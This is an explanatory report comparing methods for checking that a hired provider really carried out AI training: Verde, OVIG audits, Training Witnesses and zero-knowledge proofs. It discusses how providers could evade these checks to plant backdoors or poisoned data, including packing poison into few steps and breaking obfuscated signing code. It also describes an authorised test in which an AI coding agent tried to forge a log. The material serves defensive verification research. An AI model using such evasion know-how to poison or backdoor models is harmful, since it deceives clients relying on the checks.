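Gensyn has a commercial interest in Verde. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Verde and RepOps are used in Judge, a system for evaluating AI models' outputs, which Gensyn launched in August 2025. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes Judge's first use as a game in which models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appears step by step. Judge then evaluates the final evidence and decides the outcome. Judge runs a finished model to do this, so any dispute is about inference rather than training.

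For training, the post on Verde in production proposes an extension that requires less computation. One provider trains the model and saves checkpoints, and a second provider repeats a single interval that the blockchain picks at random. This avoids most of the duplicated work, but it also gives up the guarantee that one honest provider is enough. If one of 20 intervals is false, the cheating goes undetected 95% of the time. Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job to make cheating unprofitable.

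The company has since moved towards forecasting. Its home page, *machines that predict the future*, lists the releases of its inference package, REE, in March 2026 and its prediction market, Delphi, in April. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that a model with fixed weights settles the markets and that anyone can rerun its reasoning with REE. Rerunning the whole job is reasonable for inference, where one answer takes little computation, but this check doesn't use Verde's search for a disputed operator.

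REE also shows that a software update can break exact matching. Gensyn's *Welcome*, the front page of its developer documentation, warns that one release changed the bits produced by a single kernel, so some older receipts may fail when checked with the current version. Providers and referees in Verde would have to agree on the exact software release as well as the model and data.

Gensyn's tools for training on other people's machines are no longer active. The *Overview* of its test network states that Gensyn has paused RL Swarm, its framework for shared reinforcement learning over the internet. The documentation now covers REE, tools for Delphi, and a communication layer for AI agents, none of which checks training.

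Gensyn still works on verifiable training in its own runs. Its *News* page describes open-8b, a larger successor to OPEN-1B, as an auditable model now in training. None of these announcements describes a client who bought training from strangers and used Verde to settle a dispute between them.

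## Random audits with a measured tolerance and a deposit: OVIG

Verde catches any deviation as long as one provider is honest, but the client pays for two complete runs in slow, exact arithmetic. OVIG, a protocol by Su and colleagues, avoids most of that cost but doesn't guarantee that every deviation will be caught. A single provider puts up a deposit and trains at normal speed on whatever GPUs it has. A committee then replays a small random part of the run and accepts differences about as large as those honest machines produce. If it finds a larger one, the provider loses its pay and some or all of its deposit.

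### From the order to the payment

OVIG is meant for fine-tuning existing models. A job has four stages:

1. The client publishes the order, which fixes the starting model, the data, the optimizer, the learning rates, the random seeds, the order of the batches and the tolerance. The Merkle roots of the model and the data go on a blockchain.
2. The provider trains and saves the training state every s steps, where s is called the stride. At the end it publishes one Merkle root for all the checkpoints in order and another for the final model.
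3. A random draw picks the intervals to audit.
4. Every committee member replays those intervals from the provider's checkpoints and votes. If all of them pass, the provider receives the reward and gets its deposit back. A single failure costs it the reward and a penalty.

Each checkpoint ends one interval and starts the next, so the provider can't submit unrelated pieces of honest training. The first checkpoint must match the client's model, and the last must match the model the provider returns.

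The protocol assumes that most committee members are honest and do the replays. If most providers are honest, a member could vote to accept without computing anything and would usually be right. The committee also sees the data and the checkpoints, so OVIG doesn't suit a client with private data.

### Drawing the audit after the commitment

OVIG chooses what to audit using the provider's two Merkle roots and a random value that appears only after the provider has published those roots, so the provider can't predict the audit. The random value can be the hash of a later block or the output of a public randomness beacon, a service that issues random numbers on a schedule. Committing to results before the audit is drawn is a practice older than verifiable training. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) describes a grid computing scheme by Du and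 colleagues in which a worker commits to its results with a Merkle tree and the client then rechecks a random few.

Even with late randomness, a provider that can commit more than once could prepare several versions of the same false log, publish them all, and submit one whose draw misses the false intervals. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) consider a set of 1,000 items with ten bad ones and a sample of 100. One attempt escapes detection 35% of the time, and with five hidden attempts the chance that at least one escapes is 88%. Their protocol allows only one commitment under each agreed name. It also counts an abandoned audit as a failure, because a cheating provider could otherwise blame a technical fault after a bad draw and start again.

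OVIG needs such a rule, but Su and colleagues do not describe one. A blockchain program could enforce it by accepting only one commitment per order.

### How the committee compares two results

The tolerance comes from measurements made before the job starts. The calibrator, who is either the client or somebody it appoints, trains honestly for a few intervals and replays them on several types of GPU. Each replay ends with weights slightly different from those of the original run. The calibrator computes the gradient at both sets of weights, using the same batch, and subtracts one gradient from the other to get one difference for every trainable weight.

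For each weight, the calibrator keeps the largest difference that any GPU produced in any interval. It then lists the 1st to 100th percentiles of these differences. (The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the differences do not exceed.) It makes a second list from relative differences, which are divided by the size of the gradient, and multiplies both lists by 3 to form the boundary. In an audit, a committee member computes the same percentiles for the replayed interval, and all of them must stay within the boundary.

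A list of percentiles can catch tampering that a single distance misses. Suppose a model has 10,000 trainable weights, and the gradients from two honest machines differ by 0.001 for each weight. The straight-line distance between the gradients is 0.1. A tampered gradient that differs by 0.1 for one weight and matches exactly everywhere else is also at a distance of 0.1, so a limit on distance can't separate the two cases. The boundary for the 100th percentile would be 0.003, and the tampered gradient's largest difference is more than 30 times that.

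The case for comparing gradients instead of weights has two parts. A wrong gradient reaches the weights only after the optimizer has multiplied it by a small learning rate and perhaps clipped it, so the weights may show little trace of it. Gradients also reflect how much a change matters to the model. If the provider's weights differ from the replayed ones by a small displacement δ, the gradients differ by roughly

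H·δ

where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the loss curves. Two displacements of equal length can therefore give very different results, and the larger gradient difference belongs to the one along which the loss curves more steeply. The drawback is that a displacement along which the loss hardly curves is almost invisible.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same authors, used both the percentile lists and the factor of 3 to check single runs of a finished model.

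### Whether honest providers pass

Su and colleagues calibrated the boundary on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They tested the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In most tests they trained only a small part of each model, such as one matrix of 24.9 million weights in Qwen3-4B.

OVIG's main test calibrated the boundary on the first 100 steps and checked the next 3,000, without the threefold margin. The boundary rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. A boundary measured this early is looser than necessary later on, because honest differences usually shrink.

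They also reused boundaries from one Qwen3-4B job in another, this time with the margin. Changing the verifier's GPU caused no false rejections, and changing the adapted layers or the input length caused at most 0.1%. The highest false rejection rate was 1.1%, when they applied a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems to Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

These rates apply to single intervals, but the provider is paid only if every audited interval passes. With 25 audited intervals and a 1.1% false-rejection rate per interval, an honest provider would fail about 24% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and the committee's vote doesn't correct them. The paper assumes a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for the whole job, which requires a rate of about 0.02% per interval. The reuse tests checked 1,000 intervals each, too few to establish a rate that low, because even a test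 with no rejections is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. A client would do well to calibrate on the data it will use.

The provider has to trust the calibration. A dishonest client could avoid paying for good work by setting the boundary too tight. OVIG assumes honest calibration and has the committee check it.

### Attacks on the boundary

The first attack tests covered dropped portions of a batch, stale updates, undeclared 16-bit arithmetic and altered inputs. For each attack, Su and colleagues built runs of 1,000 intervals and attacked 200 of them, with strides from 1 to 4,000. The boundary caught every attacked interval and rejected no honest ones. At a stride of 1, the differences were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the boundary. The smallest margin came from changing a single token in Qwen3-4B's input. A provider that cheats in these ways is unlikely to pass as honest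 if the committee replays an attacked interval.

In a harder test, the provider knew the boundary and added as much of a malicious gradient as the boundary allowed. It tried to change the model's answers on 100 examples where the model was already close to choosing the wrong one. Without a check, 100 attacked steps changed 86% of the answers for Qwen3-4B and all of them for ResNet-152 and BERT-large, while under OVIG none changed.

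Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, object that any tolerance lets a cheat build up many small shifts. The Qwen3-4B results suggest that the attack tested would be very slow to do this. At a stride of 1, the median shift after 100 steps was about 1/70,000 of what was needed to change the answer. If the shift grew linearly, the attack would take around 7 million steps.

That estimate holds only for an attacker that adjusts the strength of a malicious gradient. Because OVIG covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, a more capable attacker could search for weight changes that alter the model's behaviour but hardly affect the gradient on the comparison batch. The provider knows that batch in advance because the order of the batches is public. Yao and colleagues let their attacker optimize its disturbances directly, and it never succeeded against the percentile thresholds, but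 they tested single runs of a model, not thousands of training updates. Choosing the comparison batch at random after the commitment would probably make such a search much harder.

It also excludes direct tampering with the optimizer's stored values. A replay starts from whatever values the provider committed to. The protocol includes a consistency check for these values, but the paper doesn't specify how large a difference the check accepts. The tests of boundary reuse and of cost used a plain optimizer that stores nothing, so they didn't exercise this check.

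Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the whole training state to match bit for bit, and their verifier rejected a log in which they had altered Adam's averages. Their method requires the same type of GPU and the same software on both sides. It also slows the provider throughout the run, by 13–50% for a model with 7 billion weights and by up to 79% for one with 1.5 billion.

### Comparison with earlier checks

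Su and colleagues ran the same adaptive attack against their own versions of three earlier checks. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded 86% of the time against a test for signs that the model has memorized its recent batches, taken from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Against RTTD, which compares the behaviour of models from several providers, it succeeded 64% of the time. They tested only the checks, not the complete protocols around them.

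Proof-of-learning's weight-distance check did better on Qwen3-4B at short strides. The table gives the attack's success rate against that check. The attack's success rate against OVIG was 0% in every case.

| Model | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison doesn't seem biased against the weight-distance check, whose limit was the largest distance seen between honest runs, with no threefold margin. The check fails at long strides because that limit has to grow with the drift between honest runs.

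### What an audit costs

Long strides save storage. The estimate is for a million-step run that trains only one 24.9-million-weight matrix in Qwen3-4B. Saving a checkpoint after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes. With a stride of 2,000, that falls to 46.5 gibibytes, or 1,996 times less, and the evidence sent to each committee member shrinks by the same factor. Storage is also about 1,149 times lower than with the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues, partly because those logs cover the whole model even when only one matrix is being trained. A client who trains all 4 billion weights with Adam would need much more storage. Each checkpoint would take 48 gigabytes, and the 501 checkpoints about 24 terabytes.

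For a five-member committee that audits 5% of the intervals at this stride (25 of 500), the paper reports 14.3% more computation than unverified training. That looks too low, because five members who each replay 5% of the steps repeat 25% of the run in total, and there is no obvious reason for a replay to be faster than training. The paper's prices also suggest the higher figure. It lists 4.6 hours of GPU time and a committee cost of $6.20 for this audit, but at the hourly rate implied by its single-step audits, $6.20 would pay for about nine hours, which is more than a quarter of the training time.

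Calibration adds about 10% of the run's computation, because it replays five intervals of 2,000 steps, or 1% of the run, on each of ten types of GPU. The client can reuse the resulting boundary for similar jobs. Even with calibration, the total is far less computation than a second complete run would need.

A verifier could try to reduce the number of replays by checking suspicious steps first. Xia and colleagues rank steps by the loss and update size that the provider reports, then take most of their sample from the top 15%. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the provider inflated the learning rate. When the provider skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling, because none of the skipped steps ranked near the top. They also used their knowledge of the attacks to set the sample sizes, which a real verifier can't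 do. Uniform sampling, as in OVIG, seems the safer choice for a client worried about skipped work.

### How large the penalty must be

An audit of 5% of the intervals will miss many small cheats, so OVIG relies on the penalty to make cheating a bad bet. Let R be the reward, C the cost of honest training, C′ the cost of the dishonest version, and V any private gain to the provider if the client accepts a tampered model. The audit detects the cheat with probability p and wrongly rejects honest work with probability η. The penalty is L. An honest provider can expect to earn

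(1 − η)R − C − ηL

and a dishonest one

(1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Honesty pays better if the first amount is larger. Rearranging gives

L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − η) − R

as long as p is greater than η.

Suppose the reward is 120, honest work costs 100, cheating costs 50, the detection probability is 30% and the false-rejection rate is 0.5%. With no private gain from cheating, the penalty must exceed 50/0.295 − 120, or about 50. If the provider also gains 200 from a successful cheat, perhaps because somebody has paid it to plant a backdoor, the penalty must exceed 190/0.295 − 120, or about 524.

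In the first case, much of the deterrence comes from withholding the reward. Under the corresponding formula by Yao and colleagues, a caught provider keeps its reward, so the penalty would have to be about 169 with these numbers.

A detection probability of 30% is too low an estimate for a provider that skips half the intervals, since 25 random replays would almost certainly find a skipped one. It is about right for a provider that tampers with seven of 500 intervals. Tampering with only one lowers p to 5%. If the provider saves no work but still gains 200, the penalty must then exceed 190/0.045 − 120, or about 4,100. Xia and colleagues, who leave out false rejections, get a similar result: with a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain.

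Penalties of this size can drive away honest providers, who occasionally have to pay them when an audit wrongly rejects their work. In the example, an honest provider expects a profit of 19.4 before penalties and has a 0.5% risk of being wrongly penalized, so it loses money on average if the penalty is above 3,880. No penalty can both deter the single-interval attack and leave honest work profitable. Halving the false-rejection rate to 0.25% would allow penalties between 3,880 and 7,880 to do both. Reusing a boundary on different data could raise the false-rejection rate to 24%, and an honest provider would then expect to receive 91 for work that costs 100, even with no penalty.

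The provider must also be able to afford the deposit. For auditing 5% of the intervals at a stride of 2,000, Su and colleagues calculate a required deposit of $493, while renting the GPU for the training would cost roughly $22. Auditing 10% lowers the deposit to $256 and doubles the committee's work. A large cloud company could easily cover either amount, but someone renting out a home computer might not be able to, especially for a larger job. No deposit will deter a provider that cares more about sabotaging the model than about the money.

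## Fingerprinting every step and tracing the data: Training Witnesses

A provider that wants to sabotage a model will often train it on data the client did not order. Random replays can miss a short burst of this, so another approach is to check the whole run for signs of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), describes a method that tests every checkpoint for traces of the declared data. In 2026, Liu and Sharma proposed keeping a signed record of every training step.

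### Testing what a model remembers

A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it for an example d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

where the held-out examples are ones the provider kept out of training. If the provider trained on d between checkpoints 6 and 7, M should jump between those two. The verifier measures the jump for 1% of the examples declared for each interval. If the provider invented the checkpoint, those examples should show no more of a jump than any others.

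The verifier can also use these measurements to calculate an upper limit on the share of declared data that the provider skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out examples fall below a certain level. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of skipped examples should fall below that level too. If 5% of the declared examples fall below it, the provider skipped at most about half of the declared examples. The true share is probably lower, because some examples the provider used also fall below the level. The verifier replays the intervals where the upper limit is suspiciously high.

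The provider must also derive its random seed from a hash of the whole data set. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one bit of one example changes both. This prevents the altered-image spoof used against proof-of-learning, in which the thief tailored each batch to weights they already knew.

The main tests used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Checkpoints interpolated between two real ones failed the test. When the researchers joined two separate runs, the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. The limit on skipped data distinguished a complete interval from one with 5% of its data missing. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights, and weaker near the end of training. In a model with 70 million weights,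 the limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful.

The checks need four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% of the examples. Measuring the loss on an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it so, not counting replays, the checks take about 1.3% of the training run's computation (4 × 1% / 3).

The test misses undeclared data because the verifier can't measure the model's memory of examples it doesn't have. It showed no difference when Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one interval, or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The additions made the weights move unusually far, and replaying the interval exposed them. But a provider could hide the unusual movement by dropping some declared examples to make room for the undeclared ones. The researchers acknowledged that small additions in a few intervals escape detection, so the method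 can't yet detect a planted backdoor.

### A signed record of every step

Liu and Sharma designed their system to let researchers prove which data their published models had trained on. It could also serve a client who hires a provider to train a model. The system includes a program that runs alongside the training code on the provider's machine and handles each training step as follows.

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's values and hashes of the batch.
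2. After the GPU has run the step, it records the fingerprint of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer values.
3. It derives a random number from these records, the earlier log and a secret. In about 1% of cases, the number selects the step for replay, and the program runs the step again on the provider's GPU and compares the results.
4. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous record, and adds it to the log.

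The client gives each run a one-time number and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so the provider can't keep restarting until it gets a favourable draw.

The fingerprint at the start of each step must match the one at the end of the previous step. If the provider swaps in weights with a different fingerprint between steps, the client can see the mismatch without replaying anything. A provider that cheats must therefore do so inside a recorded step, where a replay can catch it.

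The batch hashes let the client search the declared data for a particular text. One of them is a rolling hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, which treats the tokens as the digits of a large number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. To check whether a test question was in the training data, the client hashes the question the same way and looks for a match. If there is none, the question did not appear word for word in the declared batches, but the search would miss a paraphrase.

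A provider could also hide data inside the training program. To limit this, the system exports the compiled training step as a self-contained program, measures its size and signs it.

### How the fingerprint works

Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the system first reduces each weight matrix to a much smaller one. Suppose a row of the matrix has only three weights and the fingerprint is

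w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃

Changing any single weight changes the result, so a provider has to change at least two weights to keep the result the same, for example by raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1.

The real fingerprint multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q and hashes the result. The columns of Q are l random directions at right angles to one another. A change δ to one row of θ escapes notice only if

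δQ = 0

This amounts to l equations. With random directions, a change to l weights or fewer cannot satisfy them all, so a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. If a row has 4,096 weights and Q has 41 columns, the minimum is 42 weights per row.

When the program replays a step, it compares the fingerprint, all the optimizer's values and one randomly chosen weight. The more weights a hidden change alters, the more likely the chosen weight is to be one of them. Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of catching a false step whose weight changes escape the fingerprint is at least about

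p · G / N

where p is the share of steps the program replays, G is the smallest number of weights such a change could alter, and N is the number of weights in the model. For a change to one row in a model with 100 million weights, this is 0.01 × 42/100,000,000, or about one in 240 million.

That guarantee is too weak to be useful, but altered data is much easier to catch than the formula suggests. If the provider trains with Adam, a different batch also changes the optimizer's running averages, and the replay compares those in full. The main risk is that the program never replays the false step. If it replays 1% of steps, k false steps all escape with probability 0.99^k. A provider that falsifies 300 steps is caught about 95% of the time, and one that falsifies a single step about 1% of the time. A change must alter many weights to stay hidden from the fingerprint, but the provider can still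 confine it to a few steps.

### Results of the attack tests

Liu and Sharma tested the program by replacing, adding and removing training sequences. By replaying 1% of the steps, the program almost always detected tampering that was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. It also caught added data, which the memorization test does not reliably detect.

However, the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. Suppose a provider plants 300 poisoned sequences. If it puts each one in a different step, the verifier catches it about 95% of the time, but if it packs them into three steps, that falls to 3%. Packing them together might make the poison less effective, but the tests did not measure this. Replaying 10% of the steps would raise the 3% to 27%, but would also slow training further. A deposit like the one Su and colleagues require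 could deter a provider that cares about money.

Another test was a direct attack on the fingerprint. The log reveals the fixed directions, so a provider could train honestly and then try to alter the finished model without changing its fingerprint. Using a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma searched for changes that would alter its output on chosen sequences but preserve its fingerprint and its output on ordinary text. They also removed the part of each change that lay along the fixed directions. The fingerprint still detected every attempt shown in their plots.

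This result is surprising because, in exact arithmetic, a change with that part removed would leave the fingerprint unchanged. The detections probably came from rounding errors larger than the test's tolerance of about one part in 100,000. An attacker that controlled rounding more carefully might succeed, and the researchers claim security only against simple attacks of this kind. The tolerance also doesn't fit the protocol as they describe it, which hashes the fingerprint. A client whose GPU rounds differently would get a different hash and could reject an honest model.

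### Cost compared with saving every state

For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two H100 GPUs, the system increased the time per step by at most 19% and GPU memory use by at most 11%. The slowdown is small partly because the system copies data while the GPUs are waiting to communicate with each other. The client doesn't need a GPU to check the log. One processor core can check the signatures and hashes as the log arrives, without storing all of it.

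Liu and Sharma compare their system with the method in *Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026), which also replays random steps but saves the full training state. In their tests on a model with 100 million weights, their system was much faster than a version of this method. Saving full states would also take much more storage. With Adam, one state of the 2.02-billion-weight model is about 24 gigabytes, so 10,000 states would take about 240 terabytes.

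Saved states let a client or an outside verifier replay a step independently. Training Witnesses normally discards them, so nobody can replay a step later. The client has to trust the program's report that it replayed the chosen steps and that the results matched.

### Trusting a program on the provider's machine

The provider controls the machine that runs this program, including its memory and storage. Liu and Sharma protect the program with obfuscation, which scrambles its code so that someone who can run and inspect it still can't work out what it does. Hiding secret keys inside such a program is called white-box cryptography. Liu and Sharma assume that the provider can't imitate the program, copy its code for other uses, or modify it without invalidating the log.

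If that assumption fails, a provider has several ways to cheat:

- With the program's main signing key, it could write an entire log without training anything.
- With the key for one step, it could sign every later record, because the program derives each key from the one before.
- With the secret behind the random draw, it could work out which false steps would escape replay and cheat only on those.
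- By altering the comparison, it could make every replay appear to match.

The program also shares a Python session with the provider's code. It checks its functions for changes before using them, but the researchers describe this protection as best-effort.

White-box cryptography has a poor record. Cryptographers have proved that no method can perfectly hide the workings of every program, although this doesn't rule out protecting particular ones. Researchers broke the first two white-box designs for standard ciphers within about a year of publication, and later designs were broken too. In a widely used attack, the attacker records the program's memory activity as it runs and searches the recordings statistically for the key, without needing to understand the code.

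Public contests provide the clearest evidence. WhibOx (2024), the fourth in a series, invited programmers to submit programs that sign messages with a hidden key and challenged others to extract the key. The most successful attackers, mostly from Germany's federal information security office, broke 46 of the 47 programs, and other contestants broke the last one.

| Year | Hidden key used for | Programs | Unbroken when the contest ended | Longest survival |
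|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 0 | 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 0 | almost 5 days |

The signature contests are the closer match, since Training Witnesses relies on a hidden signing key. In *Attacks against Whitebox ECDSA and Countermeasures*, Bauer and colleagues (2022) attacked programs from the 2021 contest by disabling individual instructions to produce faulty signatures, combining these with correct ones into equations, and solving for the key. One family of such faults broke 39 of the 97 programs. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, by attackers and designers from that contest, notes that research on protecting this kind of signature is scarce despite growing demand.

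The contests may be harsher than real use because designers had to hand over their source code. A provider would receive only a compiled program, and Liu and Sharma could change its keys and obfuscation often. But attackers in the contests had to extract a key, while a provider could also succeed by altering the program or misusing a copy. The attackers also had little to gain, since the top prize was $600. A large training run can take weeks, longer than any of the signature programs lasted. If all copies of the program share a main key, one successful attack would compromise every client's logs until someone replaced the key.

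Liu and Sharma tested their protection by asking an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 to reverse-engineer the program and produce a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data. After eight hours, the agent had not succeeded. They acknowledge that this test does not replace a professional security audit. One failed eight-hour attempt is weak evidence, since some contest entries survived for weeks before someone broke them.

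### Replacing the obfuscated program

The formal security argument allows for a stronger version that replaces the obfuscated program with a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine). A zkVM runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so the client would no longer have to trust obfuscation. Liu and Sharma do not report the computational overhead of this version.

Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times the original computation. If that roughly holds here, having the zkVM prove a replay of 1% of the run would take about 100 times as much computation as all of training. Proving only the hashing and record-keeping would take far less, but the provider could then falsely report that every replay had matched.

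Other designs avoid secret software by having someone else replay the steps. Anyone can check a step of OPEN-1B's training against the hashes that Donaghy and colleagues published, but its reproducible matrix multiplications ran several times slower than PyTorch's standard ones. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, an auditor replays the chosen steps from checkpoints the provider saved.

A client could combine this with Training Witnesses by having the provider save occasional checkpoints and replaying a few intervals itself on the same type of GPU. That would require more storage and some GPU time, but the client's replays could still catch a provider that broke the obfuscation.

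## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A succinct proof of training is a short file that lets a client verify that the provider carried out every training step as agreed. It would remove the need for the replays, the second provider and the obfuscated software that other schemes depend on. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true.

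In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) formalized the claim that a provider has committed to a model and a data set, and that running a stated training algorithm on that data produces that model. The algorithm usually stays public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. This is fine for a client who specified the training run, but it is a problem for a company that keeps its training methods secret.

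### From a training step to a short proof

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The provider writes the training step as a long list of equations, called constraints, in these numbers. It then commits to every intermediate value, including all activations and gradients, and proves that these values satisfy the constraints.

Most of a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider claims that

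g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

adds up to 9 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds up over y only and sends the resulting formula, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9 (1 + 8).
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 36. The provider sends g(5, y) = 10 + 16y, and the verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 36 (10 + 26).
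3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where the second formula gives 74, and checks that g(5, 4) really is 74.

A provider that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at an x chosen at random from p possible values. The provider then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the false claim left at the end fails the last check. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The verifier gets the value for the last check from the provider's commitments, so it never needs the full matrices. The provider still has to work through all the terms.

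Rounding is harder to prove than multiplication. Weights are fractions, so the provider scales them up to whole numbers, a format called fixed-point. With a scale of 1,000, the product of 1.234 and 2.567 becomes 1,234 × 2,567 = 3,167,678, which now has a scale of a million. To get back to a scale of 1,000, the provider must divide by 1,000 and drop the remainder, and modular arithmetic has no such operation. The provider instead supplies a quotient q and a remainder r and proves that

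3,167,678 = 1,000·q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 1,000

The equation is easy to prove, but the limit on r needs a separate range check. Without that check, the provider could claim q = 3,000 and r = 167,678.

Functions such as exponentials and square roots cause similar trouble. The usual solution is to publish a table of permitted input-output pairs and have the provider prove that it used only those pairs. Proving takes longer with a larger table or more lookups. For softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of exponentials, a sum, a table of reciprocals and several consistency checks.

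The resulting proof covers a fixed-point calculation, but GPUs normally train in floating-point, which would produce different weights. The proof applies to the model the client receives only if the provider also trains in fixed-point, and the client then has to accept any loss of quality.

The last stage combines the proofs of separate steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system in which the proof for each step also shows that the previous step's proof was valid, so the final proof covers the whole run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

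### What researchers have proved so far

The table lists proving times for training. The systems use different hardware and number formats, so the times show the scale of the problem but can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression with 1,024 features | 70 minutes for the whole run, plus preparation |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step of 16 images |
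| zkDL | 8-layer network with 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step of 64 examples |
| VeriLoRA | Language model with 7 billion weights, LoRA only | 253 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens |

Logistic regression is a very simple classifier with one weight per feature. Garg and colleagues trained theirs on 262,144 records in about 1 second, and proving the training took some 4,200 times as long. Their method uses a succinct proof for additions and multiplications and a technique called MPC-in-the-head for rounding. In MPC-in-the-head, the provider simulates several parties who each hold a random-looking share of the numbers, commits to what each party sees, and opens a random few for inspection. Rounding is easy for such parties, but a proof made only this way would be as large as the computation. The combined proof was under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the data, and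 took 27 seconds to check.

Arun and colleagues quoted about 15 minutes per training step when they compared Verde with cryptographic proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for Kaizen and identifies the model as VGG-11. The 22 minutes in the table comes from the first version of the Kaizen paper. Both figures are for an image classifier less than a hundredth the size of the smallest language models now in common use.

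*zkDL* (2023) generated proofs in under a second per training step for a network with the same number of weights. It runs on GPUs and has a special proof for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also proves different layers and steps together instead of in the order of training.

VeriLoRA (2026) extended training proofs to language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. The original weights stay fixed, so the provider commits to them once and reuses that commitment at every step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured the proving times in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. For the 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitment to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds per step whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Total proving time grew from 38 to 253 seconds over that range, mostly because of work on the intermediate values. In full training, every weight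 changes at every step, so the provider would need a new commitment each time. The one-off commitment takes 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, which suggests that full training would add minutes to every step.

Xia and colleagues reported that VeriLoRA's proof takes 11,100 times as long as an ordinary training step, while VeriLoRA's developers reported a factor of about 1,000. The lower figure looks more accurate. A factor of 11,100 implies that an ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds, but an A100 running at top speed needs at least 90 milliseconds to process 2,048 tokens with 7 billion weights, even without computing gradients. Xia and colleagues' baseline probably covered only part of the model.

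A 1,000-fold overhead is affordable for a small job. At 253 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 steps would take about 70 hours on one GPU, or roughly $140 at $2 an hour. The verifier took 40 seconds per step, far longer than the step itself, so a client who may see the data and weights would finish sooner by repeating the training. VeriLoRA therefore makes sense mainly when the provider wants to keep the data or weights private.

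*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses that weakness by folding the steps into one certificate. Its proof should fail if the provider skips or reorders an update, changes a setting, or includes an example outside the approved data. Xia and colleagues list proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and checking times under 200 milliseconds. They found no stated model size, so the speed is hard to judge.

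Much of the overhead comes from memory. Proving one LoRA step for the 7-billion-weight model requires about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one card only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The 13-billion-weight version peaked at 56 gigabytes, so it would not fit on a 40-gigabyte card. GPUs are also poorly suited to the arithmetic, because many proof systems use 256-bit numbers and the circuits that make GPUs fast at AI handle 16 bits or fewer.

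Liang and colleagues verify a finished model's test score rather than its training. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check. Committing first stops the trainer from tuning a secret model to the test. The method does little for a client who bought training. That client holds the weights and can run the test itself, and a good score does not show that the provider did all the training steps.

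### A proposal for the largest runs

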